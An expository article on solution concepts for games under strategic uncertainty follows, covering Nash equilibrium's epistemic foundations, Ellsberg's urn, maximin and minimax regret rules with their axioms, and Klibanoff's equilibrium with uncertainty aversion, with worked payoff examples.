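# Minimax regret equilibria and equilibria under Knightian uncertainty

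## Nash equilibrium and the missing prior

Game theory studies situations in which what one person gets depends on what others do. Its standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This concept relies on the strong assumption that each player has a correct probability distribution over the others' play and maximizes expected payoff against it.

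Minimax regret equilibria and equilibria under Knightian uncertainty are solution concepts for players who face strategic uncertainty, meaning that they do not know what the others will do. These players cannot or will not express their uncertainty as a single probability distribution. In some of the concepts, a player judges a strategy by the lowest expected payoff it might bring. In others, the player judges it by regret, the extra payoff that a different choice might turn out to have brought. Economists developed most of these concepts from the 1990s on.

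### A game with three equilibria

A game in strategic form has a set of players. Each player has a set of actions, called pure strategies, and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Players choose without seeing each other's choices. Payoffs are utilities, so a player who knows the probabilities prefers the option with the higher expected payoff. A player may also choose an action at random, using a probability distribution called a mixed strategy.

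The coordination game below comes from Klibanoff's *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* (1996). Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose L with probability q. Then U gives her an expected payoff of 2q and D gives her 1 − q. Her best reply, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given her belief, is U if q is above 1/3 and D if q is below 1/3. At 1/3 the two give the same expected payoff, so any mixture is a best reply. Player 2's position mirrors hers. Neither player can rule out a strategy by strict dominance, which requires one strategy to give a higher payoff than another whatever the opponents do. For player 1, U is better than D against L but worse against R.

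A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are best replies to one another. This game has three. At (U, L) both players get 2, and at (D, R) both get 1. In the third, each player chooses the first strategy with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Their choices then fail to match with probability 4/9, and each player has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than in either pure equilibrium.

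The mixed equilibrium is also odd because player 1 is indifferent between U and D, so her own payoffs give her no reason to mix in exactly those proportions. One way to resolve this is to interpret the probabilities as player 2's beliefs about what player 1 will do. Player 1 then picks a definite action, and player 2 assigns probability 1/3 to U. Lo (1995), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, describes a Nash equilibrium under this interpretation as an equilibrium in beliefs, not in strategies.

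### What would make the beliefs correct

Klibanoff separates two conditions in Nash equilibrium, that players choose optimally given their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. The first can easily hold without the second. For example, if player 1 expects R and plays D, while player 2 expects U and plays L, each chooses a best reply to what they expected, but each gets 0.

What would rule out such a mismatch? Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, set out to find the weakest sufficient conditions. They begin with an easy case. If players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, almost by definition. (To "know" something here means to give it probability 1.)

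Their main results replace knowledge of choices with knowledge of conjectures, where a conjecture is the probabilities that a player attaches to the others' actions. With two players, if each knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Under these conditions, any action of player 1 to which player 2 gives positive probability must be a best reply to her conjecture, and the same argument applies with the players swapped. This result rules out the mismatch above, because if player 2 knew that player 1 expected R, he would expect her to play D.

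Games with three or more players need stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows why the common prior is needed. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between 2 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and 0 if they do not. All three agree that Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time. But Matt thinks the coins match with probability 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. Everyone's conjectures and rationality are common knowledge. Yet in a Nash equilibrium the two coins are independent, so the bet is worth only 1.5 and Matt should refuse it.

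These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. The theorems assume that players know the other side's conjectures, and it is hard to say how they would learn them. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers like her, though they add that they do not want to make too much of it.

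### What rationality alone leaves

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked which strategies players could choose if their beliefs need not be correct and only the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. They called these strategies rationalizable. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponents that gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. In two-player games, one finds these strategies by deleting all strictly dominated strategies and repeating this in the smaller game until none are left.

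In the coordination game, no strategy is eliminated. Player 1 can justify playing D by expecting player 2 to play R, and can justify that expectation by supposing that player 2 expects D. She can justify U in the same way. All four cells of the table are therefore consistent with common knowledge of rationality, including the two in which both players get nothing. Bernheim concludes that Nash play follows only with an additional restriction on what players expect. He regards this restriction as a psychological hypothesis that is plausible in some games and not in others.

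So rationalizability gives a player a list of strategies to take seriously, with no probabilities attached.

### Where the probabilities might come from

Experience is the obvious source of a prior, but players meeting for the first time have no experience of each other. Bernheim doubts that repetition helps as much as economists tend to assume, because players who know they will meet again are playing one larger game once. Shared culture can partly replace experience. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But a native who must meet a tourist has no obvious place to go if each knows the other's habits.

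Suppose both players in the coordination game are convinced that people play Nash equilibria, and each knows that the other is convinced. Player 1 still does not know whether to expect L or R, because the game has three equilibria.

Then there is doubt about the other player's rationality. Klibanoff has a game in which very little of it is enough:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
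| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, −100 |

For player 1, U strictly dominates D. If player 2 is sure that she is rational, he expects U and plays R. The outcome (U, R) is the only Nash equilibrium and the only rationalizable outcome. But if she plays D, R gives him −100. If she plays D with probability d, L gives him 4d and R gives him 2 − 102d, so L is at least as good once d reaches 1/53, or about 1.9 per cent. To choose well, he would have to tell a 1 per cent chance that she plays D from a 3 per cent chance, though he may never have met her. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, cite a wide range of experiments on dominated strategies in which most subjects seemed unsure whether the others were rational.

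### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian would say that the player should form a probability distribution anyway. The case for this rests on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices under uncertainty obey his consistency axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some subjective probability distribution. Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied this idea to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treating an opponent's move as one more uncertain event. They found that this makes conventional distinctions, such as that between zero-sum and other games, much less important.

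John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away the valuable information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The objection is strong in the game with the −100, where that information singles out one outcome, but much weaker in the coordination game, where rationality excludes nothing. A prediction there requires an additional rule for selecting among equilibria. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later proposed one, risk dominance, which picks (U, L).

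Another reply is that even if the player should have a prior, Savage's axioms do not determine which one. They require consistent choices but, as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler stress in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, do not restrict the content of beliefs. In the coordination game, a player 1 who gives L probability 0.3 should play D, and one who gives it 0.4 should play U, and both beliefs are consistent with the theory. She could use the principle of indifference, which gives L and R probability one half each, and play U. Those probabilities would reflect only her ignorance, but Gilboa and colleagues point out that the Bayesian model treats them exactly like probabilities based on a thousand observations. Renou and Schlag call any subjective assessment of this kind "largely arbitrary". Savage himself was more cautious than many of his followers. Binmore (2017)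 recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a "small world", roughly a setting whose possibilities the decision maker can survey in advance.

This does not refute the Bayesian position, because an arbitrary prior still yields a coherent choice. A critic needs a reason to think that sensible people would refuse to act on such a prior.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known reason comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). It builds on a distinction that economists credit to Frank Knight (1921) between risk, where the probabilities are known or calculable, and uncertainty, where they are not. Uncertainty in this sense is called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity.

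An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you choose between bets that each pay $100:

| Choice | One bet wins on | The other wins on |
|---|---|---|
| First | red | black |
| Second | red or yellow | black or yellow |

Most people take red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. No single prior supports both choices. Red has probability 1/3, so preferring red to black means giving black a probability below 1/3. In the second choice, black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while red or yellow wins whenever the ball is not black. Preferring black or yellow therefore means giving "not black" a probability below 2/3, and so black a probability above 1/3. The argument does not depend on the utility of $100, so attitudes to risk cannot explain the pattern.

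Many of the people Ellsberg questioned kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict with Savage's axioms. Klibanoff uses this persistence to distinguish their pattern of choices from ordinary errors. People who choose intransitively, for instance, often want to correct themselves once they notice the inconsistency.

The usual choices make sense if the decision maker considers a set of distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and black has anything from 0 to 2/3, and the decision maker values each bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on red then has value 1/3 and a bet on black has value 0, so the decision maker prefers red. A bet on black or yellow has value 2/3 and a bet on red or yellow has value 1/3, so the decision maker prefers black or yellow.

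### Belief sets

The concepts for games apply this device to opponents instead of the urn. Player 1 has a belief set, a closed and convex set of distributions over her opponents' play, rather than a single probability q that player 2 chooses L. In a two-by-two game this set is an interval of values of q. She is a Bayesian player if the interval is a single point, and she rules out nothing if it runs from 0 to 1. With several opponents, the set may include distributions in which their actions are correlated, even if they choose independently. Klibanoff's example is a player who knows that two others grew up with the same social norm but doesn't know what it is.

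A convenient way to build such a set is ε-contamination. The player believes that the opponents follow a given profile σ* with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε they may do anything. In Renou and Schlag's notation the belief set is

Π = {(1 − ε)σ* + εσ : σ any distribution over the opponents' actions}.

In the coordination game, suppose player 1 expects L in this sense, so that q ranges from 1 − ε to 1. If ε is below 2/3, every q in this interval is above 1/3, and U is her best reply throughout. If she expects R instead, q ranges from 0 to ε, and D is her best reply throughout only if ε is below 1/3. The better equilibrium therefore holds for values of ε up to twice as large. Beyond these limits, U is best against some distributions in the set and D against others, so the rule "choose a best reply" no longer determines her choice.

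An equilibrium concept for such players therefore needs three things. The first is a criterion for ranking strategies when the ranking depends on which distribution in the set is used. This may be maximin (the highest guaranteed expected payoff) or minimax regret (the smallest worst-case regret). The second is a belief set, or some other representation of doubt such as a capacity, a measure of belief whose weights on an event and its complement may sum to less than one. The third is a condition that ties beliefs to actual play, because without one any belief would be admissible. Nash equilibrium requires the belief to equal actual play. Klibanoff, and later Renou and Schlag, require only that the belief set contain it, but Klibanoff's players use maximin and Renou and Schlag's use minimax regret. Lo also uses maximin but has a stricter condition on beliefs, under which a player may consider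 an opponent's strategy possible only if it is a best reply for that opponent.

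## Choosing without probabilities by maximin and by minimax regret

Statisticians first proposed maximin and minimax regret for a single decision maker who does not know the state of the world. She chooses an act f from a menu F, and her payoff in state ω is u(f, ω). In a game, the states are the opponents' actions and the acts are the player's own strategies.

### The two rules

Abraham Wald set out maximin in a book of 1950. The rule judges an act by its lowest payoff:

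choose the f in F with the highest min_ω u(f, ω).

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, three years before he published his theorem on subjective probability. The regret of f in state ω is the best payoff that any act on the menu gives in that state, minus the payoff of f:

r(f, ω) = max_{a ∈ F} u(a, ω) − u(f, ω).

The rule judges an act by its highest regret:

choose the f in F with the lowest max_ω r(f, ω).

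The acts f and g below are a case of an example in Renou and Schlag.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff | Highest regret, menu {f, g} | Highest regret, menu {f, g, h} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| **g** | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 9 | 15 |
| **h** | −10 | −10 | 20 | −10 | – | 20 |

Suppose first that the menu contains only f and g. Maximin picks g, because its worst payoff is 0.1 and f's is 0. The best payoffs in the three states are 0.1, 10 and 5. The regrets are the shortfalls from these, which are 0.1, 0 and 0.5 for f and 0, 9 and 0 for g. Minimax regret picks f, because its largest regret is 0.5 and g's is 9.

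Now add h. Maximin still picks g. But the best payoff in state 3 is now 20, which raises the regret of f there to 15.5 and that of g to 15. A decision maker who must pick one act outright now prefers g to f, although she does not pick h. (Renou and Schlag's own third act pays only 10 in state 3, which is too little to reverse the ranking.)

These formulas treat every distribution over the states as possible. If the decision maker has a belief set Π, the rules become:

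- maximin: choose the f with the highest min_{π ∈ Π} Σ_ω π(ω) u(f, ω);
- minimax regret: choose the f with the lowest max_{π ∈ Π} Σ_ω π(ω) r(f, ω).

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, axiomatized maximin over Π. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, and Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, axiomatized minimax regret over Π. If Π contains a single distribution, both rules reduce to maximizing expected payoff. Expected regret is the expected best available payoff minus the expected payoff of the act f, and with one distribution the first term is the same for every act. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out that with several distributions this term varies across distributions. The two rules can then select different acts.

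A small restriction on beliefs changes the choices in the example. Suppose the decision maker thinks each state has a probability of at least m. The lowest expected payoff is then 14.5m for f and 0.1 + 5.8m for g, so maximin also picks f once m exceeds 1/87, or about 1.1 per cent. With h on the menu, the highest expected regret is 15.5 − 30.9m for f and 15 − 21m for g, so minimax regret picks f again once m exceeds 5/99, or about 5.1 per cent.

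### Which axiom each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several such criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate his results, and list six axioms that maximin and minimax regret share:

- The ranking of the acts on a menu is complete and transitive.
- An act that pays more in every state ranks higher.
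- Small changes in payoffs do not make the ranking jump.
- If two acts are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either.
- The labels of the states and acts do not matter (symmetry).
- Splitting a state into two copies with the same payoffs changes nothing (column duplication).

The last two express complete ignorance about the states. Together they rule out the principle of indifference, because splitting a state in two changes the probabilities it assigns.

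Maximin and minimax regret differ on two further axioms. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking of f and g not depend on what else is on the menu. Minimax regret violates this axiom, as the example with h showed. It satisfies only a weaker version, in which adding an act does not change the ranking if, in each state, some existing act is at least as good as the new one.

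The other axiom, independence, requires that if f ranks above g, then a mixture of f with any act k ranks above the same mixture of g with k. Maximin violates this. Let k = (10, 0, 0), and suppose a coin toss decides whether the decision maker gets the act she chose or k. Choosing f is now worth (5, 5, 2.25), and choosing g is worth (5.05, 0.5, 2.5). Maximin, which picked g without the coin toss, now picks f. Minimax regret picks f in both cases, because the coin toss halves every regret. Maximin satisfies independence only when k has the same payoff in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this weaker condition certainty-independence.

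A Bayesian with a single prior satisfies both of these axioms but cannot be completely ignorant in Milnor's sense:

| | Single prior | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | yes | no | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry and column duplication together | no | yes | yes |

Puppe and Schlag show that, given the six shared axioms and payoff ranges that overlap across states, maximin is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and certainty-independence, and minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies independence and the weaker condition on extra acts. Milnor had used a different axiom for regret, column linearity, under which adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state leaves the ranking unchanged. Later authors, including Stoye, replaced column linearity with independence, which makes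 the comparison with expected utility more direct.

Belief sets enter when we drop symmetry, because the decision maker may then regard some states as more likely than others. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices satisfy their axioms acts as if she had a utility function and a closed, convex set of distributions, and maximized her lowest expected utility over that set. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her choices determine this belief set uniquely, so an observer could in principle infer it from them, much as Savage's theorem lets an observer infer a prior.

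### Is the worst case enough?

The usual complaint about maximin is that it gives up a lot to gain very little. Renou and Schlag's example works for any large number in place of 10. With 1,000, f becomes (0, 1000, 499.5) and g becomes (0.001, 1, 500). Maximin still picks g, which yields 0.001 more than f in state 1 and 0.5 more in state 3, but 999 less in state 2. Renou and Schlag argue that a criterion should be based on the states where the choice matters most, not those where payoffs are lowest.

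*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in infrastructure planning. If every plan does badly in one disastrous scenario, maximin chooses the plan that does slightly less badly there, regardless of how the plans compare in other scenarios. For example, planners deciding how much electricity generation to build in Britain do not know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The cost of hydrogen infrastructure does not depend on their decision, yet it would affect what maximin recommends. It cancels out of regret because it is the same for every plan.

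Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325. But here the rules are compared by expected cost under known probabilities, which their users don't have.

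One argument for maximin is Gilboa and Schmeidler's objection that full independence ignores hedging. In the coin-toss example, k pays out in state 1, where f and g are both poor, so it works as insurance, and someone who has it can reasonably stop worrying about state 1. Puppe and Schlag add that Milnor's axioms for maximin do not always require a focus on the worst state. Suppose a firm's profit can only be 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. A rule that ignores the recession and applies maximin to the boom alone satisfies all the axioms, because the symmetry axiom gives no way to compare states that have no payoffs in common. The axioms for minimax regret have the same gap.

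The complaint is also much weaker when the belief set is small. A decision maker who gives each state a probability of just over 1.1 per cent already avoids the bad choice in the first example. Maximin over a belief set becomes more cautious as the set widens, so the dispute becomes mostly about how wide the set should be.

Minimax regret is also cautious, but it can favour a different choice from maximin. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) describe a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are, which the client will not. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 in the first and −4,999 in the second.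 Going back is best under maximin. Checking is best under minimax regret, because its highest regret is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either alternative. Checking also has the highest expected utility if the two cases are equally likely, but continuing is best if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51, and going back is best if the probability of ten is 0.51.

### Is menu dependence irrational?

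Anderson and Zachary show that if an act is the only best one in some state, someone can always make it the minimax regret choice by adding a new option that is not itself chosen. Like h above, the new option does extremely well in the state that favours the act and badly in every other state. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret as part of its yearly choice of network projects, and a firm might propose a project only to influence which others are chosen. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the planner builds projects X and Y if Z is unavailable, but only Y if Z is available.

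Comparing acts in pairs can also produce a cycle. Take x = (0, 1, 2), y = (2, 0, 1) and z = (1, 2, 0). Between x and y, the decision maker's highest regret is 2 for x and 1 for y, so she picks y. By the same reasoning she picks z over y and x over z. With all three on one menu, the highest regret is 2 for each and she is indifferent. The ranking on any single menu is transitive, so the cycle appears only when she compares choices from different menus. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) therefore represents regret with a choice function, which lists the chosen acts for every menu, because a single preference order can represent maximin but not regret.

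Renou and Schlag do not find menu dependence disturbing, because experiments show that people's choices do depend on the other options available, but this is weak support. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, discuss an experiment in which 36 per cent of subjects chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters added an unattractive second pen, 46 per cent of another group chose the Cross pen. Minimax regret cannot explain this shift, since adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state does not change the regret of the existing options. Even if minimax regret could explain the observed effects, they would not show that menu dependence is reasonable.

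A better defence is that adding h raises the most the decision maker can miss in state 3 from 0.5 to more than 15, which gives someone who wants to limit missed opportunities a reason to pay more attention to that state. The critic will reply that h does not change the payoffs of f or g. Both points are correct, but they reflect different views of what a cautious person should guard against.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule depends continuously on regrets, never rewards higher regret and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some fixed probabilities. A modified minimax regret rule that keeps the first two properties must therefore either violate independence of irrelevant alternatives or in effect use probabilities. Stoye uses this connection to define a person's ambiguity as her violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

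Menu dependence is less of a practical worry in games, because the rules fix each player's menu and no rival can add an option to it. Adding a strictly dominated strategy also has no effect on regret. But the modeller still decides which strategies to include, and one that does very well against a single unlikely action and badly otherwise can change the prediction even if nobody plays it.

### Regret without the emotion

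The axioms restrict how choices relate to one another, without reference to feelings. Renou and Schlag stress that people who satisfy them behave only "as if" they wished to minimize their maximal regret. "Regret" can still be read psychologically, and Hayashi describes his decision maker as driven by anticipated regret.

In psychological theories, regret is part of how a person experiences an outcome. In *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks* (Gollier, 2016), for example, a person's utility depends both on what she receives and on the best payoff she gave up, and she can weigh her regret using ordinary probabilities. Minimax regret leaves the payoffs unchanged and uses regret to compare acts when probabilities are missing. This difference can affect behaviour, because someone who dislikes feeling regret may prefer never to find out what she missed, while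 minimax regret counts the loss whether or not she learns of it.

"Regret" has a third sense in machine learning, in the term "no-regret algorithm". Such an algorithm chooses an action in each round, and its regret is the total payoff the best single action would have earned over all the rounds minus the total the algorithm earned. It has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, tends to zero or below. Suppose player 2 in the coordination game alternates between L and R, and player 1 always plays U. She earns 2 and 0 in turn, and no other fixed action would have earned more, so her cumulative regret is zero after any even number of rounds. But in each round in which player 2 plays R, she could have earned 1 by playing D. Minimax regret counts that loss of 1 because it compares her payoff with that of the best reply to player 2's action in that round.

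### A game against Nature

One can restate both rules as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. The decision maker plays against Nature, a fictitious player who picks the distribution over states. Lim and Park write Nature's payoff in state ω as c(ω) minus the decision maker's payoff, where c(ω) is zero for maximin and the best payoff available in ω for minimax regret. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, the decision maker's equilibrium strategy is optimal under the corresponding rule. Nature's equilibrium strategy is a "least favourable prior", and the decision maker's strategy maximizes her expected payoff against it.

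With only f and g on the menu, Nature's maximin strategy is to choose state 1 for certain, and g is the best reply. Under minimax regret, if the decision maker may randomize, Nature chooses state 2 with probability 1/19 and state 3 with probability 18/19, which makes the expected payoffs of f and g equal. The decision maker plays f with probability 18/19 and g with probability 1/19. Her expected regret is 9/19 in both states 2 and 3, slightly below the maximum regret of 0.5 from choosing f for certain.

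Nature chooses differently under minimax regret and maximin in an example from *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026). A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a signal reports it correctly with probability p. The decision maker knows only that p lies between 1/2, where the signal is pure noise, and 1, where it is always right. After seeing the signal "1", she states a probability a that the state is 1, and her loss is the squared error. Someone who knew p would state p, so her regret relative to that person is (p − a)². If Nature always chose p = 1, she would state 1, but Nature could then raise her regret by choosing p = 1/2. In equilibrium, Nature chooses 1/2 and 1 equally often, and she states 3/4. Her regret is 1/16 at both extremes and smaller in between. Under maximin, Nature would always choose pure noise, and she would ignore the signal and state 1/2.

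Renou and Schlag observe that, in this sense, a person who minimizes maximum regret is indistinguishable from a Bayesian with a particular prior. But that prior comes from the decision problem and need not describe what she believes. In the earlier example, adding h raises Nature's probability for state 2 from 1/19 to 31/71, or about 44 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about state 2, and the decision maker now mixes f with h. Lim and Park show that the distinction between this prior and her beliefs matters when information arrives later. Updating the least favourable prior by Bayes' rule always justifies keeping to the original plan, but a decision maker who never held that prior may want to abandon the plan.

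## Equilibrium when players hold sets of beliefs

When maximin is extended from a single decision maker to a game, the unknown states are the other players' choices. An equilibrium concept must then connect each player's set of beliefs to what the others do. Klibanoff and Lo make this connection differently, and Lo's approach requires players to know much more about each other.

### Klibanoff's definition

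An equilibrium with uncertainty aversion, as Klibanoff calls his concept, consists of a mixed strategy σ_i and a closed, convex belief set B_i for each player i. Let u_i(σ_i, p) be player i's expected payoff from σ_i if the others' actions follow the distribution p. The strategies and belief sets form an equilibrium if, for every player i:

1. no other mixed strategy gives player i a higher value of min_{p ∈ B_i} u_i(σ_i, p);
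2. B_i contains σ_{−i}, the distribution that the others' actual strategies generate.

Condition 2 allows players to have imprecise beliefs about what the others will do, as long as they do not rule out what the others actually do. In Klibanoff's example, a baseball player knows that the opposing pitcher cannot throw a split-fingered fastball. The player may be unable to assign probabilities to a slider and a curveball, but neither would surprise him.

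If every B_i contains a single distribution, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the Nash equilibria. Condition 2 requires that distribution to be σ_{−i}, and condition 1 then makes σ_i a best reply to it. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions with B_i = {σ_{−i}}.

If every B_i contains all distributions, condition 2 holds whatever the others do. Condition 1 then requires σ_i to maximise player i's guaranteed expected payoff, so everyone uses a maximin strategy. Between these extremes, the modeller can make the belief sets as wide or narrow as seems realistic. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind because it has a Nash equilibrium.

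### Mixing as a hedge

In the coordination game, both players get 2 at (U, L), 1 at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. U is the better reply if the probability q of L is above 1/3, and D if it is below. Suppose player 1 thinks that q lies somewhere between a and b, with a < 1/3 < b. U guarantees her 2a and D guarantees her 1 − b, both less than 2/3. If she plays U with probability x, her expected payoff is

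2xq + (1 − x)(1 − q) = (1 − x) + (3x − 1)q.

At x = 1/3 the term in q vanishes, and her expected payoff is 2/3 whatever player 2 does. With a higher x her worst case is q = a, and with a lower x it is q = b. Either way, her guaranteed payoff is below 2/3, so x = 1/3 is her only optimal choice.

The same holds for player 2. The mixed Nash equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion, but both players now strictly prefer to mix, whereas in Nash equilibrium they are indifferent. Under ε-contamination, a player switches to this mixture once ε is so large that no single action is the best reply to every belief in the set.

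Klibanoff presents this as a new justification for some mixed equilibria. It does not cover all of them, because a hedge depends on the player's own payoffs, while a Nash mixture has to make the opponent indifferent and so depends on the opponent's. The two coincide in the coordination game because the players have the same payoffs. They differ in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to match but prefer different outcomes:

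| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

To hedge, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and player 2 plays L with probability 2/3. Each leans towards the outcome that the other prefers, because equalizing the payoffs requires more weight on the less rewarding action. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the probabilities are 2/3 for U and 1/3 for L. If both belief sets are wide enough, mutual hedging is an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

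### The payoff-shift test

Now change the coordination game by giving player 1 an extra 1 whenever player 2 plays L, and giving player 2 an extra 1 whenever player 1 plays U:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets her extra 1 whichever row she chooses, so it does not affect her best reply to any single distribution. U is still better when q is above 1/3, and the game has the same three Nash equilibria. But D now pays 1 for certain. The old mixture guarantees only 2/3, its payoff if player 2 plays R. If her belief set includes any q below 1/3, player 1 strictly prefers D. (Her regrets do not change, so minimax regret passes this test.)

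Klibanoff's general condition explains the difference. Suppose strategy σ guarantees at least as much as strategy σ′. No mixture of the two is strictly better than σ if and only if some distribution in the belief set both gives σ its lowest expected payoff and makes σ at least as good as σ′. Under such a distribution, a mixture's expected payoff is an average of σ's lowest expected payoff and something no higher, so the mixture cannot guarantee more than σ does. In a two-by-two game, a simpler test works for every belief set. A player never strictly prefers to mix if one of the opponent's actions is a worst case for both of hers. In the original game, U has its lowest payoff against R and D has its lowest against L. After the change, R is a worst case for both.

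Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on how one regards hedging. A critic can say that a payment player 1 receives whatever she chooses should not affect her choice. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's point about insurance applies, because the extra 1 arrives in the case where D used to pay nothing. A modeller who uses maximin must therefore know the players' total payoffs against each action of the opponent, including outside income that varies with that action, whereas Nash equilibrium requires only the payoff differences between a player's own actions.

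Klibanoff uses this sensitivity to help predict play. In one well-known game, both players get 9 if they choose (U, L) and 7 if they choose (D, R). If only one player chooses the first action (U or L), that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. U is optimal only if every distribution in player 1's belief set gives L a probability of at least 7/8. Mixing does not help, since R is the worst case for both of her actions. The wider the belief sets, the more likely the players are to choose (D, R), and Klibanoff leans towards predicting it for strangers who have not played the game before. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance also selects (D, R) here. The two approaches differ in the original coordination game, where risk dominance selects (U, L) but maximin players under complete uncertainty mix.

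### After the coin has landed

The idea that a coin can remove ambiguity comes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Raiffa asked people what they would pay to name a colour and win $100 if a ball of that colour came out of an urn. The answers clustered around $30 for an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and were typically much lower for an urn with unknown proportions. He pointed out that one can draw a ball from the unknown urn without looking, toss a coin, and say "red" for heads and "black" for tails. This wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn should be worth at least as much as the known one.

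Klibanoff accepts the argument but notes that it does not remove Ellsberg's paradox. A maximin player values the free choice of colour in the unknown urn at least as highly as in the known urn, because she can toss a coin to choose the colour. She may still prefer a fixed bet on red in the known urn to the same bet in the unknown urn, since she cannot randomize over a colour that is already fixed.

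A player who mixes may not want to carry out the action that the device selects. Suppose player 1 in the coordination game considers every q possible, mixes, and the device selects D. Playing D now guarantees her only 0, while randomizing again would guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3. The reasoning that led her to mix therefore implies that she should keep randomizing forever. Klibanoff borrows the economist Mark Machina's reply that someone who preferred the mixture may be content with D once she has borne the risk of getting U. Readers who do not accept this can suppose that the players commit themselves, for example by giving instructions to agents.

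Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, identifies a problem with this reply. Before the toss, an ambiguity-averse person prefers an even chance of slightly less than the full prize to a bet on black in the unknown urn. If her plan is to bet on black after heads, following through means that she must now rank that bet at least as high as the even chance. But the coin is independent of the urn, so the toss gives her no information about it. She must either reverse her preference for no reason or abandon her plan. Bade also finds that people who always follow through make choices that an observer could attribute to Bayesians. People who keep their original preferences mix only between actions that are each optimal on their own, so they never strictly prefer to mix.

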